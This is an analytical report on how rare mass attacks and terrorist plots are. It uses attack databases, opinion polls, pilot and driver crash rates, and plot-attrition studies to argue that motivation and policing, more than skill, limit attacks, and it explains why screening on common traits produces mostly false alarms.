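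The weapons attackers chose are better evidence of whether they needed technical knowledge. The Violence Project and the FBI counted only shootings, so the Secret Service's data are more useful. Attackers used guns in 126 of the 173 attacks, blades in 28, vehicles in 18, blunt objects in six, explosives in three and fire in three. In two of the shootings, attackers had built their own guns. At most five attacks, or 3%, therefore involved explosives or a homemade gun, which might have required technical knowledge that an ordinary adult lacks. Adding the fires, most of which would need no special knowledge, brings the total to at most eight, or just under 5%.

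This estimate assumes that an ordinary adult can use a gun, which is more reasonable in the United States than in countries where few people have ever held one. Its threshold is also low, since the attacker only had to harm three people. Training might well increase deaths per attack even if it is not needed to carry one out.

Kallenborn, Ackerman and Tinsley, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argue that terrorists can carry out shootings, stabbings and vehicle attacks without a sophisticated organisation or technical know-how. They cite the Nice lorry driver, who appears to have become radicalised and planned his attack within a few weeks. They also note that Islamic State gave some recruits special training for such attacks, which suggests that the group thought skill would make the attacks more effective.

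Like any count based on victims, the 3% figure leaves out people whose attempts failed, so it does not show that hardly anyone wants to use a more complicated method. In 37 of the attacks, the attackers brought weapons they never used, including pipe bombs.

### What the records leave out

The Violence Project and Secret Service data come from public sources such as news reports and court records. Reporters cover school shootings, attacks with many deaths and attacks with assault rifles more than other attacks, so researchers can learn more about those attackers. Silver and colleagues had police files, which are usually better, but they could use only 63 of the FBI's 160 cases. Those 63 attacks killed more people on average and were more likely to end in suicide than the ones they left out.

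Over half of the shooters in the Violence Project's database died at the scene, so nobody could interview them. Researchers have to reconstruct their motives from the shooters' writings and relatives' memories, and both can mislead. A manifesto gives the motive the attacker wanted people to see, and relatives may reinterpret old behaviour once they know about the attack. Peterson and Densley's team interviewed only five imprisoned shooters.

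Journalists rarely report that an attacker had *not* been bullied or had *no* debts, as Clemmow and colleagues point out, so it can be difficult to tell "no" from "unknown". The way researchers code a trait can also matter a lot. The Violence Prevention Project reports in its summary that 50% of shooters had seen a mental health professional at some point, but on its database page it reports that 18% had received mental health treatment.

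Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)*, examined 175 perpetrators of mass public shootings, all of whom had identifiable warning behaviours. The sample is therefore useful for learning what warnings look like, but not for estimating how many shooters give any.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Silver and colleagues call their study purely descriptive and say they did not compare the shooters with the general population or other criminals, except on mental health and suicidal behaviour. A finding that half of attackers had money troubles means little unless we know how common such troubles are among other people.

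### Why common traits do not identify attackers

Clemmow and colleagues tried to fill this gap. They turned the traits that researchers had recorded for lone-actor terrorists into a survey of 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. For sensitive subjects, they also tested an indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. This method gave impossible results, including an estimate that minus 40% of people had been in contact with extremists online. They therefore used the answers of the 706 people they had asked directly.

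The terrorists were more likely than the general public to have a criminal conviction, a diagnosed mental disorder, military experience or a recent crisis. But members of the public more often reported many ordinary troubles, including money problems, bereavement, difficult relationships and chronic stress. They averaged 5.3 of the non-sensitive situational stressors, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists.

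Members of the public described their own experiences, while the information on terrorists came from open sources, which seldom mention a broken promise or a snub. The comparison therefore doesn't show that terrorists lead easier lives. Almost all of the terrorists were men, compared with 45% of the people surveyed, which could explain some of the gap in traits such as military service. The survey sample also wasn't representative of the population. Still, the results show that many supposed warning signs are common among people who will never attack anyone.

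Nearly 20% of those asked had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons. The more common a trait is, the less it can raise the estimated risk for people who have it. Even if every attacker had expressed a desire to hurt others, people who had done so would attack at only about eight times the average rate (1/0.128). If the average were one per million, theirs would be about eight per million. The same calculation gives about 30 per million for people with access to a stockpile of weapons.

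Combining traits helps identify attackers, but almost everyone with both traits would still not be one. Suppose every attacker had both of these traits and the two were unrelated in the general population. About 0.4% of people would have both, and roughly one in 4,200 of them would be an attacker. In reality the traits are probably related and many attackers lack at least one, so the combination would identify attackers less well. A very common trait, such as using an AI chatbot, is almost no help by itself.

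A much better test would still run into trouble. Imagine one that is 99% accurate, so that it flags 99% of future attackers and clears 99% of everyone else, and suppose that one person in a million is a future attacker. In a population of 100 million there are 100 attackers, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,900 people, which is about a million. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is:

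**99 / (99 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0001**

Only about one in 10,000 of the people flagged would be a real attacker. Investigators would have to investigate a million innocent people and would still miss one attacker. For half of the flagged people to be real attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one in a million innocent people.

One per million is also a high estimate. US public mass shootings occur at a rate of 0.012 per million person-years. At that rate, about one flagged person in 840,000 would attack within the year, if each attack has one attacker.

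Repeating the test would solve the problem only if its mistakes were independent. If they were, a second test of the same quality would cut the false alarms from a million to 10,000, and a third would cut them to 100, about the number of attackers still flagged. But tests that rely on the same traits tend to make the same mistakes. If one test wrongly flags a man for anger, debts and an interest in guns, any other test that looks for those traits will probably flag him too.

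Starting with a smaller group helps far more. Many attackers disclose their intention beforehand, so the authorities could apply the test only to people reported for talking about an attack. If one in 1,000 of those people would go on to attack, then among 100,000 of them the test would flag 99 of the 100 attackers and 999 others, so about one flagged person in 11 would be an attacker. The Secret Service's approach, behavioural threat assessment, also starts from reports of worrying behaviour. The agency says that no profile of an attacker exists, and that threat assessment is meant to find people who may need intervention, not to predict who will become violent.

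## How few people with a motive or the means ever attack

Far more people approve of mass violence than ever commit it. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), written days after the London Bridge attack, terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins argued that such an attack takes little preparation or skill, that anyone can get a vehicle or a knife, and that al-Qaeda and Islamic State were both urging followers to do whatever they could. He estimated that about 60,000 men in the United States held a favourable view of violent jihadists. In the nearly 16 years after 11 September 2001, 25 homegrown jihadists carried out attacks there.

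Sympathy is a risk factor for attacking, but very few sympathisers attacked. The 25 attackers were about 0.04% of the 60,000 sympathisers, or one man in 2,400. Jenkins describes them as "a few ten-thousandths of 1%", which is about a hundred times too low and looks like a slip. Spread over 16 years, the 25 come to about 26 attackers per million sympathisers a year. Targeted public shootings in the United States ran at about 0.06 per million residents in 2025, so sympathisers seem to have attacked at roughly 400 times the ordinary rate, though the two counts use different definitions.

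Jihadist attacks in the United States over those years killed an average of five people each. If 1% of the 60,000 had each carried out an attack that deadly, about 3,000 people would have died, more than on 11 September. These men could have attacked without being taught anything or supplied with anything exotic.

### How solid the 60,000 is

The estimate appears to be based on Pew Research Center's 2011 survey *Muslim Americans*, whose figures match the ones Jenkins quotes. The survey found that 5% of American Muslims had a very or somewhat favourable opinion of al-Qaeda, while 70% had a very unfavourable one. It had 1,033 respondents, according to the Star Tribune, so the estimate of 60,000 men depends on the answers of about 50 people. With sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere between about 4% and 6%.

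A larger problem is that the answers don't reliably identify potential attackers. Having a "somewhat favourable" opinion of al-Qaeda is very different from wanting to kill anyone, so counting everyone who gave that answer makes the pool look too big. Some people who did admire the group would not have told a pollster, which makes the pool look too small. Even so, only a tiny share of sympathisers attacked, whether the real number of sympathisers was 10,000 (one in 400) or 180,000 (one in 7,200).

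Asking about violence in general gives an even less useful estimate of how many people have a motive. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Muslims Concerned About Their Place in Society* (2017) reports that 12% of American Muslims thought killing civilians for a political, social or religious cause could often or sometimes be justified. Among all American adults the figure was 14%, which would be about 35 million people. Some of these respondents were thinking of other situations, such as a man in his eighties who approved of it "just in self-defense".

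The figure of 25 attackers also understates how many people were motivated to attack, because it excludes those who were stopped. Jenkins says the authorities thwarted more than three-quarters of the plots in the United States, most of which involved one person. Including those plotters would raise the total to about 100 or more, or one sympathiser in 600. But undercover agents took part in some of these plots, and Jenkins concedes that not every one would have led to an attack.

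His explanations for the low number mostly concern motivation. Holding an extreme view does not make someone willing to act on it, and it is hard to persuade a stranger over the internet to commit murder and probably die. Going online can even substitute for violence, since people can boast and threaten there and then switch off the computer. He also credits relatives who intervene and the fear of informants, which keeps conspiracies tiny. That fear results from policing, but it also reduces motivation, because a person who expects to be caught may never begin.

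The sociologist Charles Kurzman reached a similar conclusion about the whole world in *The Missing Martyrs*. He calculated that Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims over 25 years, and fewer than one in 100,000 since 11 September 2001, as quoted in Religion.info's *Book sociologists seeks to explain the dearth of extremist Muslim terrorism* (2011). That is at most about 2.7 recruits per million Muslims a year over the whole period, and about one per million a year since the 2001 attacks. Jenkins's 25 attackers come to about 0.5 per million a year when divided by all 3.3 million American Muslims instead of by sympathisers alone. Kurzman's figures count recruits, most of whom received little training and dropped out, so the share who attacked anyone must be lower still.

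Kurzman also notes, in The Christian Century's *The missing martyrs*, that terrorists complain on their websites about Muslims failing to join them. Osama bin Laden made the same complaint, according to Deseret News' *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists*. This is weak evidence on its own, since every movement wants more members, but terrorists would have good reason to notice if something other than a lack of recruits were the main limit.

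### Why polls overstate the number of people willing to kill

Polls regularly find that a large minority of Americans supports political violence, yet the country had only 48 incidents of it in 2019, against about 1.2 million violent crimes. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) set out to explain this gap. They ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people and found two faults in the earlier polls.

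The first was vagueness, because when a question asks about "violence", one person may imagine a scuffle at a protest and another a murder. Westwood and colleagues instead described a specific assault or killing and asked whether the suspect's actions were justified.

The second fault was that bored respondents inflated the total. A widely used question offers five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and counts the top four as support for violence. Someone who picks an answer at random therefore has an 80% chance of being recorded as a supporter. In one of the experiments, 31% of respondents couldn't recall which state the story they had just read took place in. If that many people answered at random and everyone else rejected violence completely, the poll would report:

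**0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8%**

A quarter of the country could therefore appear to support violence when nobody did. Correcting both faults lowered the median estimate from 18.5% to 2.9%, and Westwood and colleagues estimated that support was at most 6.86% under generous assumptions. Kalmoe and Mason, whose question they had criticised, replied that the article played down the role of partisanship. That dispute is mainly about what causes violent attitudes, and it matters less for estimating how many people would act on them.

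Later polls with more precise questions also give low figures. Support for partisan murder was about 3% before the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and fell to 1% afterwards, according to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025). A survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions also found far fewer supporters than ordinary polls do, according to *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA at Ohio State.

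Even these small percentages represent far more people than there are attackers. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, asked people how willing they would be to kill someone if they thought violence was justified for a political aim. Of 8,248 respondents, 1.8% (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 2.3%) said they would be very or completely willing, which would be nearly five million US adults. Random answers could account for some of this. Two of the four options counted as willing, so the whole figure would appear if 3.6% of respondents answered at random.

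If all five million meant their answer, and a different one of them carried out each of the 48 incidents in 2019, about one in 100,000 of them would have acted that year. Not all of those incidents were attempts to kill. Saying yes to a hypothetical question doesn't commit anyone to acting, and the wording of the question already includes a justification. This report counts people as motivated only once they start to prepare, which polls can't measure.

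### Pilots

Motivation is easier to isolate in people who already have the skill and equipment for an attack. Airline pilots are the obvious group, since any of them could kill a hundred people or more on an ordinary working day.

Kenedi and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical journals, accident databases and news reports up to April 2015 for deliberate crashes in civil aviation, excluding terrorism. They found six cases in which an airline pilot crashed, or tried to crash, an aircraft with passengers on board. The first was a Japan Air Lines flight in 1982, in which 24 people died, and the last was Germanwings Flight 9524 in March 2015, in which 150 died. The six cases killed 572 people, including five of the pilots. Kenedi and colleagues classify three of the six as only "probable", including the deadliest, EgyptAir Flight 990.

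The review gives numbers of flights but not of pilots, so a rate per pilot-year needs some assumptions. There were 18 million commercial flights in 1998, which is the middle of the period from 1982 to 2015. Taking that as a typical year gives about 600 million flights in 33 years. If each flight had two pilots and a pilot flew about 250 times a year, those flights represent:

**600 million × 2 / 250 = 4.8 million pilot-years**

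Six deliberate crashes in 4.8 million pilot-years is a rate of about 1.25 per million. With so few events, chance could account for a rate between about 0.5 and 2.7 per million. Allowing for pilots who fly anywhere from 200 to 400 times a year widens the range to roughly 0.4 to 4. Counting only the three cases that Kenedi and colleagues treat as certain would halve the central estimate. Starting the count in the year of the first crash raises the rate slightly.

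The count may also be too low. Kenedi and colleagues think investigators identify suicide only when the evidence is incontrovertible, so their count is a minimum. It leaves out Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014, though some in the media suspected a deliberate act. The crash of a China Eastern airliner in 2022, after the review ended, raised similar suspicions. Adding both would bring the total to eight, but the extra years would also add flights, which would offset most of the increase in the rate.

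A rate of about one per million a year is tiny for people who could kill so many others, especially given how many pilots are unhappy. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression in airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1% had thought within the past two weeks about harming themselves or being better off dead. If every deliberate crash came from that group, about 30 in a million of its members would crash an airliner each year. This is close to the rate for Jenkins's sympathisers, surely by coincidence.

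Most pilots who use an aircraft to kill themselves kill nobody else. Kenedi and colleagues found 65 pilot suicides and 13 cases in which a pilot killed others or tried to, so about five in six did not try to kill anyone else. *Suicide by Aircraft* (Bills, Grabowski and Li, 2005) examined 37 American cases over 21 years and found that suicidal pilots were less likely to have someone else on board than pilots in accidental crashes. This suggests that many chose to be alone, and that the pattern does not only reflect the fact that many small planes carry one person. In 1999 a grounded Air Botswana captain stole an airliner with nobody else on board, announced that he would crash it, and flew it into two parked planes.

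However, the pilot evidence doesn't entirely support the view that only motivation matters. The rate of deliberate airliner crashes, 1.25 per million, is about 100 times the rate of mass public shootings among Americans and about 40 times the rate among American men. Constant access to the means might lead some people to attack others when they would otherwise have killed only themselves.

The more likely explanation is that a gunman has to decide to kill repeatedly, while looking at the people he shoots, whereas a pilot who wants to die at work kills everyone on board in a single act, whether or not he cares about them. Those deaths count as a mass killing even when they are incidental to the suicide, so the pilot figure may reflect suicidal intent more than the wish to kill many people.

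Pilots are also an unusual group. Aviation authorities screen them for mental illness and monitor their health and drug use, and a pilot who seems unwell can lose his licence. The rate could well be higher if the general population had the same power. Pilots are also not entirely free to act. Five of the six crashes came after the other pilot had left the cockpit, and in the sixth the crew fought the captain for the controls and 147 people survived. Screening is unlikely to find the few remaining attackers by their motives, since the same review found no common pattern that would identify them (Werfelman, *No Clear Pattern*, Flight Safety Foundation, 2016).

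### Drivers

Most of these problems don't apply to drivers. Almost every adult in the United States can drive and has access to a car, and nobody screens their mental state or sits beside them ready to take the wheel. Jenkins put the average death toll of vehicle rampages, excluding the Nice attack, at about five, which is comparable to many mass shootings.

The Secret Service data described earlier include 18 vehicle attacks from 2016 to 2020. The United States has roughly 225 million licensed drivers, so the rate is about 0.016 attacks per million driver-years, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.025 that accounts only for chance. That is fewer than four attacks a year from a group that includes nearly every adult. Pilots deliberately crashed airliners at nearly 80 times the drivers' rate.

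Part of the gap must come from suicide, because a driver who wants to die can do it alone. Kenedi and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Baltimore that attribute between 2% and 7% of car crashes to suicide. The United States has more than 30,000 fatal crashes a year. If even 2% of those are suicides, more than 600 drivers a year kill themselves on the road, compared with four who drive at a crowd.

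Policing doesn't explain much of why vehicle attacks are rare either. An attack that needs no purchases, accomplices or training gives the police very little to discover, so there is no reason to think they foil hundreds of them. Lack of skill or equipment explains even less, because nearly everyone passes every step in the chain for this kind of attack except the first.

The figure of 0.016 per million understates how many Americans want to commit a mass attack, because many of them prefer another weapon. The same data include seven times as many attacks with guns. The 173 attacks with all weapons come to about 0.14 per million adults a year. This is still very low, even though guns are easy to get in the United States.

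A driver who attacks a crowd will almost certainly die or go to prison, and this must deter some people who would like to do it, so the low rate also doesn't show that everyone else is peaceful. By the definition used here, the people who are deterred lack motivation because they don't want to attack enough to begin, but their restraint depends on the consequences. A method that let the attacker stay anonymous might attract people who would never consider driving into a crowd, and we can't estimate how many from the rates of attacks by pilots and drivers.

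Lack of motivation is the main constraint only on attacks that are already easy. Teaching a few willing people to carry out complex attacks could still multiply the number of those attacks, as in the earlier example of the perfect instructor.

### Do terrorists want to kill as many people as they can?

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that even the people who do attack are seldom trying to kill as many as possible. The argument starts from the low death tolls. In the older terrorism dataset that Clauset and colleagues used, about 62% of attacks hurt nobody. Yet a few individuals with no organisation have killed dozens of people after hardly any preparation. In 1982, the South Korean policeman Woo Bum-kon killed at least 56 people after a drunken argument with his girlfriend. Gwern asks why groups with money and years to plan usually achieve so little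 if one angry man can do that.

Stupidity might explain one such group, but Gwern thinks it can't explain nearly all of them for over a century. The better explanation is that they want something else. That may be publicity, which a spectacular attack serves better than a deadly one. Gwern prefers the explanation that people join terrorist groups for companionship and excitement, which the dull, solitary work of killing efficiently wouldn't provide.

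The security technologist Schneier, in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), also thinks that deaths are a tactic and not the goal. He argues that an attack has to frighten the public and impress the group's backers, and that after 11 September small attacks no longer impressed anyone. In his view, attacks are also rare because there are few terrorists and because organised plots are harder than they look. A conspiracy has to bring together people, a plan and materials without anyone making a mistake. He concedes that terrorism is easy for a loner who doesn't mind dying.

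Schneier's claim about small attacks has not held up well. Jenkins notes that by 2017 both al-Qaeda and Islamic State were calling for the kind of cheap, simple attack that Schneier thought too minor for them.

Gwern's comparison is also flawed because it sets the deadliest individuals in history against ordinary terrorist groups. The typical lone attacker isn't very deadly either. More than half of the 20 public shootings that the Rockefeller Institute of Government listed for 2025 killed fewer than four people. A fair comparison would use typical cases for both or the deadliest cases for both. In one of the deadliest group attacks, the 19 hijackers of 11 September killed an average of more than 150 people each.

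Death tolls are also weak evidence of how many people attackers wanted to kill. An attacker who wanted to kill hundreds and failed can have the same death toll as one who never wanted to kill that many. The far-right attacker in Norway spent months on a car bomb that killed eight people, but this does not show that he intended to kill only eight.

Still, independent evidence suggests that many mass killers don't try to kill as many people as possible. Kenedi and colleagues noticed that in all six airliner cases, everyone killed was on board and no pilot had crashed into a residential area. Most attackers in the earlier studies had a personal grievance, and a man who wants revenge on his employer gains nothing by killing more strangers.

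A minority of attackers do want to kill as many people as possible. Examples include al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Psychiatrists use the term "pseudocommando" for a lone killer who picks a crowded place in order to kill as many people as he can. Ambition therefore varies a great deal among attackers. Because a few extreme attacks cause a large share of all deaths, this minority could matter more than everyone else combined. Knowing what *most* terrorists want therefore does little to settle how dangerous terrorism is.

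### People who want to end humanity

The people at the far end of that range say they would kill everyone. The philosopher Émile Torres catalogued them in *Who would destroy the world?* (2018). Some are religious believers who think they must help bring about the apocalypse. Some are radical environmentalists who regard humans as a disease of the planet, and others believe that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. Still others have a private hatred of mankind, such as one of the two Columbine school shooters, who wrote in his journal about wanting to wipe out the species.

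The catalogue shows that some people would do such a thing, but not how many. Most of its entries are people who wrote something down, which this report doesn't by itself count as motivation. The gap between sympathisers and attackers is another reason for caution. If one person in ten million held this wish, there would be 800 of them in the world. If they acted as rarely as Jenkins's sympathisers did, at one in 2,400 over 16 years, the expected number who tried in that time would be about a third.

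That figure is only an illustration, since both inputs are guesses. People who want to end the world may be more committed than people with a somewhat favourable view of al-Qaeda, or most may only write or daydream about it. A low rate is much less reassuring for weapons that could kill millions than for vehicle attacks, because one attacker could cause mass death rather than a few deaths. At present, people who want to end the world also lack the skill and materials for such weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo is the only group of this kind that got far into preparing weapons.

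### How motivation changes over time

These rates are all averages over particular periods, and the number of motivated people changes over time. The political scientist David Rapoport divides modern terrorism into four waves, each driven by a different cause: anarchism from the 1880s, anti-colonialism from the 1920s, the New Left from the 1960s and religion from 1979. Each of the first three lasted about a generation and then faded. The anarchist wave faded because fewer people wanted to be anarchists, not because guns, explosives or crowds became scarce.

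The waves are tidy only in hindsight, and nationalist groups in particular have been active in several of them. But the idea is a useful warning that base rates may not carry over from one wave to the next. Jenkins's 16 years fall inside a single wave, so 26 per million is the rate at which one ideology drew people in one country at one time, and a new cause could draw a larger or smaller share.

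Opinion polls are poor at detecting these changes. The share of American Muslims with a very unfavourable view of al-Qaeda rose from 58% in 2007 to 70% in 2011, but the share who thought violence against civilians could be justified in defence of Islam hardly changed. Wintemute and colleagues found that the proportion of Americans who thought violence usually or always justified for at least one political aim rose from 32.3% to 35.6% between 2024 and 2025, while willingness to kill fell slightly.

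Motivation may also spread from one attacker to the next, and there is some evidence of this among pilots. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that suicides by aircraft among general aviation pilots in the United States were 3.68 times as common in the year after 11 September 2001. Kenedi and colleagues list a 2002 case in which a 15-year-old student pilot flew into an office building and killed only himself.

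The evidence for copycats after Germanwings is much weaker. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* compared American crashes in the two years after the incident with those in the five years before. Suicides made up three of 454 fatal accidents afterwards (0.66%) and six of 1,292 before (0.46%). At the earlier rate, 454 accidents would include about two suicides on average, and three or more about a third of the time by chance. Only one passenger died in all nine cases, so even if the effect is real, it consists almost entirely of pilots killing only themselves.

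Studies covering much the same years disagree about whether mass shootings in the United States prompt imitation. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) fitted a model used for earthquakes and epidemics to American data. It estimated that each mass killing with a firearm prompts an average of 0.3 more within about two weeks. Since those would prompt others in turn, imitation would account for about 30% of the total. *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (Lankford and Tomek, 2018) tested whether the attacks clustered more than chance would predict and found no significant evidence that they did.

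Rare events often fall close together by chance, which makes a short-lived effect very hard to establish. Both studies also look for imitation within days or weeks, but many shooters plan for longer. If a teenager reads about Columbine for two years before attacking a school, he is imitating someone, but a test for clusters within two weeks would not detect the imitation.

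## How many plots are stopped or fail

A count of attackers excludes people who prepared a mass attack but never launched it, so it doesn't show why attacks are rare. Policing prevents most attacks if the police stop nine plots in ten, but if they stop only one in ten, attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone plots them.

Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) compares the attacks the public hears about to the tip of an iceberg. The Norwegian researcher Petter Nesser has spent two decades tracking jihadist plots in Europe, including those that never became attacks. He began in 2003 with a file of newspaper articles. His master's thesis on European terrorism, which he submitted the same month that jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, covered only foiled plots.

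### Deciding what counts as a foiled plot

An attack leaves victims and damage, but the evidence for a foiled plot may be little more than an arrest and an official statement. Nesser (2015), in *Chronology of Jihadism in Europe 1994–2015*, therefore assesses how well the sources document the perpetrator, the target and physical evidence such as bomb materials. In a 2019 lecture published by the University of Oslo, he explained that plots with good evidence on all three go into his first category and those with good evidence on two go into his second. He excludes plots that are uncertain on all three. He also keeps updating each case, because a plot can look quite different at trial than in the first news reports.

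These rules include some important cases that other records omit. The Global Terrorism Database covers failed attacks but not plots that the authorities foiled before any attempt (Dahl 2011, *The Plots that Failed*). It therefore has no entry for the 2006 plot to bring down several transatlantic airliners flying from Britain, which Nesser thinks could have killed more people than jihadists had killed in Europe since the 1990s.

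Researchers also disagree about what to call an attempt that goes wrong. When a man tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and his device went off without killing anyone, the US government's counterterrorism centre recorded an attack, while Dahl recorded a failure. For mass shootings, Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, call an incident "completed" only if at least four people die, and "attempted" if it kills or injures someone but fewer than four die. By the definitions used here, all of these are launched attacks.

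### Plot attrition

Plot attrition is the share of all plots that never become launched attacks. In the lecture, Nesser put the yearly average for jihadist plots at about 50% in Europe and about 75% in the United States. The figures came from a then-unpublished study by Nesser and the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, which compared attacks in the Global Terrorism Database with datasets that include foiled plots.

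He added that this meant roughly two foiled plots for every attack in Europe and three in the United States. The American figures are consistent, but the European ones aren't, because 50% attrition means one foiled plot per attack and two would mean 67%. Averaging across years could explain the mismatch. If one year had four foiled plots per attack (80% attrition) and the next had one foiled plot per four attacks (20%), the average attrition would be 50% but the average ratio would be about two. A mistake is more likely, because the American figures match without any such effect.

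Nesser's later work supports an estimate that somewhat more than half of jihadist plots in Europe are stopped or fail. In *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, Nesser (2024) finds that counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, or about 1.4 foiled plots per attack. His lecture mentions 81 plots by followers of Islamic State between 2014 and 2017, of which 39 became attacks and 42 (52%) did not.

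START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) also supports the American figure. It covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017 and reports that 82% were wholly or partly foiled. That is higher than the share that were stopped or failed, because some partly foiled plots also partly succeeded. Twenty-five plots had some success, and six failed entirely through the plotters' own mistakes or changes of mind. The remaining 90, or 74%, were foiled without any success. The two studies may share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

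Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) compiled American plots of every ideology from 1990 to 2021 in *The Mobilization Puzzle*. They found that the authorities had foiled 63.8% of the plots meant to kill or injure at least four people.

| Source | Plots covered | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oslo | Jihadist, Europe | Yearly average attrition | About 50% |
| Nesser | Jihadist, Western Europe | Attack activity that attack counts miss | 58.2% |
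| University of Oslo | Jihadist, United States | Yearly average attrition | About 75% |
| START | Jihadist, United States, 1993–2017 | Foiled without any success | 74% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Mass-casualty, any ideology, United States, 1990–2021 | Foiled before an attempt | 63.8% |

No comparable estimate exists for attackers without an ideology. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes 640 American cases from 1995 to 2020, drawn from 27 databases, and includes foiled plots by people with personal grievances. But the proportion of foiled plots in this data reflects how the researchers searched. They deliberately collected more cases from the later years, and they found so many credible threats against schools that they stopped before collecting them all.

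Attrition varies so much that attack counts can mislead badly. Nesser reports that Britain foils 74% of its jihadist plots and France 41%. If each country had 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59, and people would look for something in French society to explain a difference that came from policing. (Israel reported 70% for Palestinian suicide bombings in the early 2000s, and a Norwegian study put Jordan's figure near 85%.)

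Counting attacks without foiled plots can also mislead people about trends. Jihadist attacks in Europe fell by about half in 2018, but attacks and foiled plots together still outnumbered those in any year before 2015. Many people concluded from the fall in attacks that the threat was disappearing along with Islamic State's territory.

### How far a mass-casualty plot gets

Jensen and colleagues also found that, of every 100 mass-casualty plots, about 64 were foiled, eight failed when attempted, and 28 ended with the plotter using a weapon against the target. Only nine killed or injured four or more people, so a database that requires four casualties would miss the other 91.

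About 36% of plots were launched. If nobody had stopped any plots, and the other plotters had done as well as those who got through, there would have been at most 2.8 times as many attacks. A quarter of launched attacks reached four casualties, so if all of them had, there would have been four times as many attacks of that size. On this rough comparison, the share of launched attacks that fell short of four casualties was larger than the share of plots that were never launched. Attacks could have fallen short because of poor skill, but also because of luck, armed guards or people running away.

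Counting only the eight plots that failed at the attempt understates how many plotters lacked capability, because when police arrest a plotter first, nobody learns whether he could have built a working device. Of the attacks that were launched, 23% failed. At that rate, about 15 of the 64 foiled plots would have failed anyway, and the true number could be higher because the foiled plots were often more ambitious. Plot datasets therefore probably overstate how much policing matters and understate how much skill matters.

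Success has also become less common. Plotters achieved their immediate goals in 48.4% of plots in the 1990s and 25.4% in the most recent decade of the data. Better policing after 2001 may explain some of this, but the mix of plots also changed. Many of the earlier plots were property crimes such as arson, which succeeded 76% of the time.

### Who stops plots

Tips from ordinary people start many of the investigations that foil plots. According to Jensen and colleagues, community members alerted the police to 33% of the foiled mass-casualty plots, and relatives and friends to almost 10%. Informants and undercover agents were the first source for about 25%, and investigations into other crimes for 14%. The role of tips is even larger in RAND's data, where public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*.

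START's figures for jihadist plots look very different. Surveillance was the main way of foiling 36% of them, informants 29%, and tips from the community and families 17% combined. One reason for the difference is that American agencies watched jihadists more closely than other extremists after 2001. Another is that Jensen and colleagues recorded how the police first heard about a plot, while START recorded what mainly foiled it.

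In a 2006 case, a tip from the public and FBI informants both helped to stop a plot. Six men planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied. A shop worker saw men firing what he thought were automatic rifles. Unsure what to do, he talked to his family that night, then told his managers and called the police the next day. His tip began the case, and the FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests with an informant's help. Informants or undercover agents helped to foil 316 of the plots that Jensen and colleagues studied, about half of those foiled.

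Dahl examined 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans from 1987 to 2010, including 73 overseas. Fifteen failed when the plotters attempted them, the plotters called off nine, outsiders thwarted 128, and 24 failed for unclear reasons. Tips, informants or undercover agents helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted. Intercepted calls and internet messages helped stop 11, and interrogating detainees helped stop seven. Eight plots ended partly because the plotters happened to meet an alert police or customs officer.

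As Dahl admits, a study of unsuccessful plots can't show that these methods work, because informants may have been present in successful plots as well. Jensen and colleagues studied both successful and unsuccessful plots, and found that either an informant or a bystander's tip cut a plot's chance of success by more than 90%. That probably exaggerates the effect, since police can only place an informant in a plot they already know about, and those plots may be clumsier than the rest.

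START's data suggest that a plot's outcome depends mostly on whether anyone notices it. The authorities discovered 81 jihadist plots before the final stage, and only 12 of those reached it. In most of the 12, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotter to use them. Another 30 plots came to light only when the attack was under way.

Stopping school shootings depends even more on ordinary people. Riedman examined 124 cases in *Four ways school shootings are averted* and found that the plot was exposed mainly by students in 42%. School police officers played a part in 15%, anonymous tip lines in 10%, and physical security measures such as searches in only 6%.

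### Leakage

Tips are possible because many plotters disclose their intention beforehand, which researchers call leakage. Riedman found that 54% of the school plots stopped away from school grounds involved a suspect who had posted or texted about the plan. Jensen and colleagues found expressed or implied threats in 48% to 67% of plots by jihadists, white supremacists, nativists and anti-government extremists. Plotters who made threats were significantly less likely to succeed. A conversation with an AI chatbot can also leave a record of a plotter's intention.

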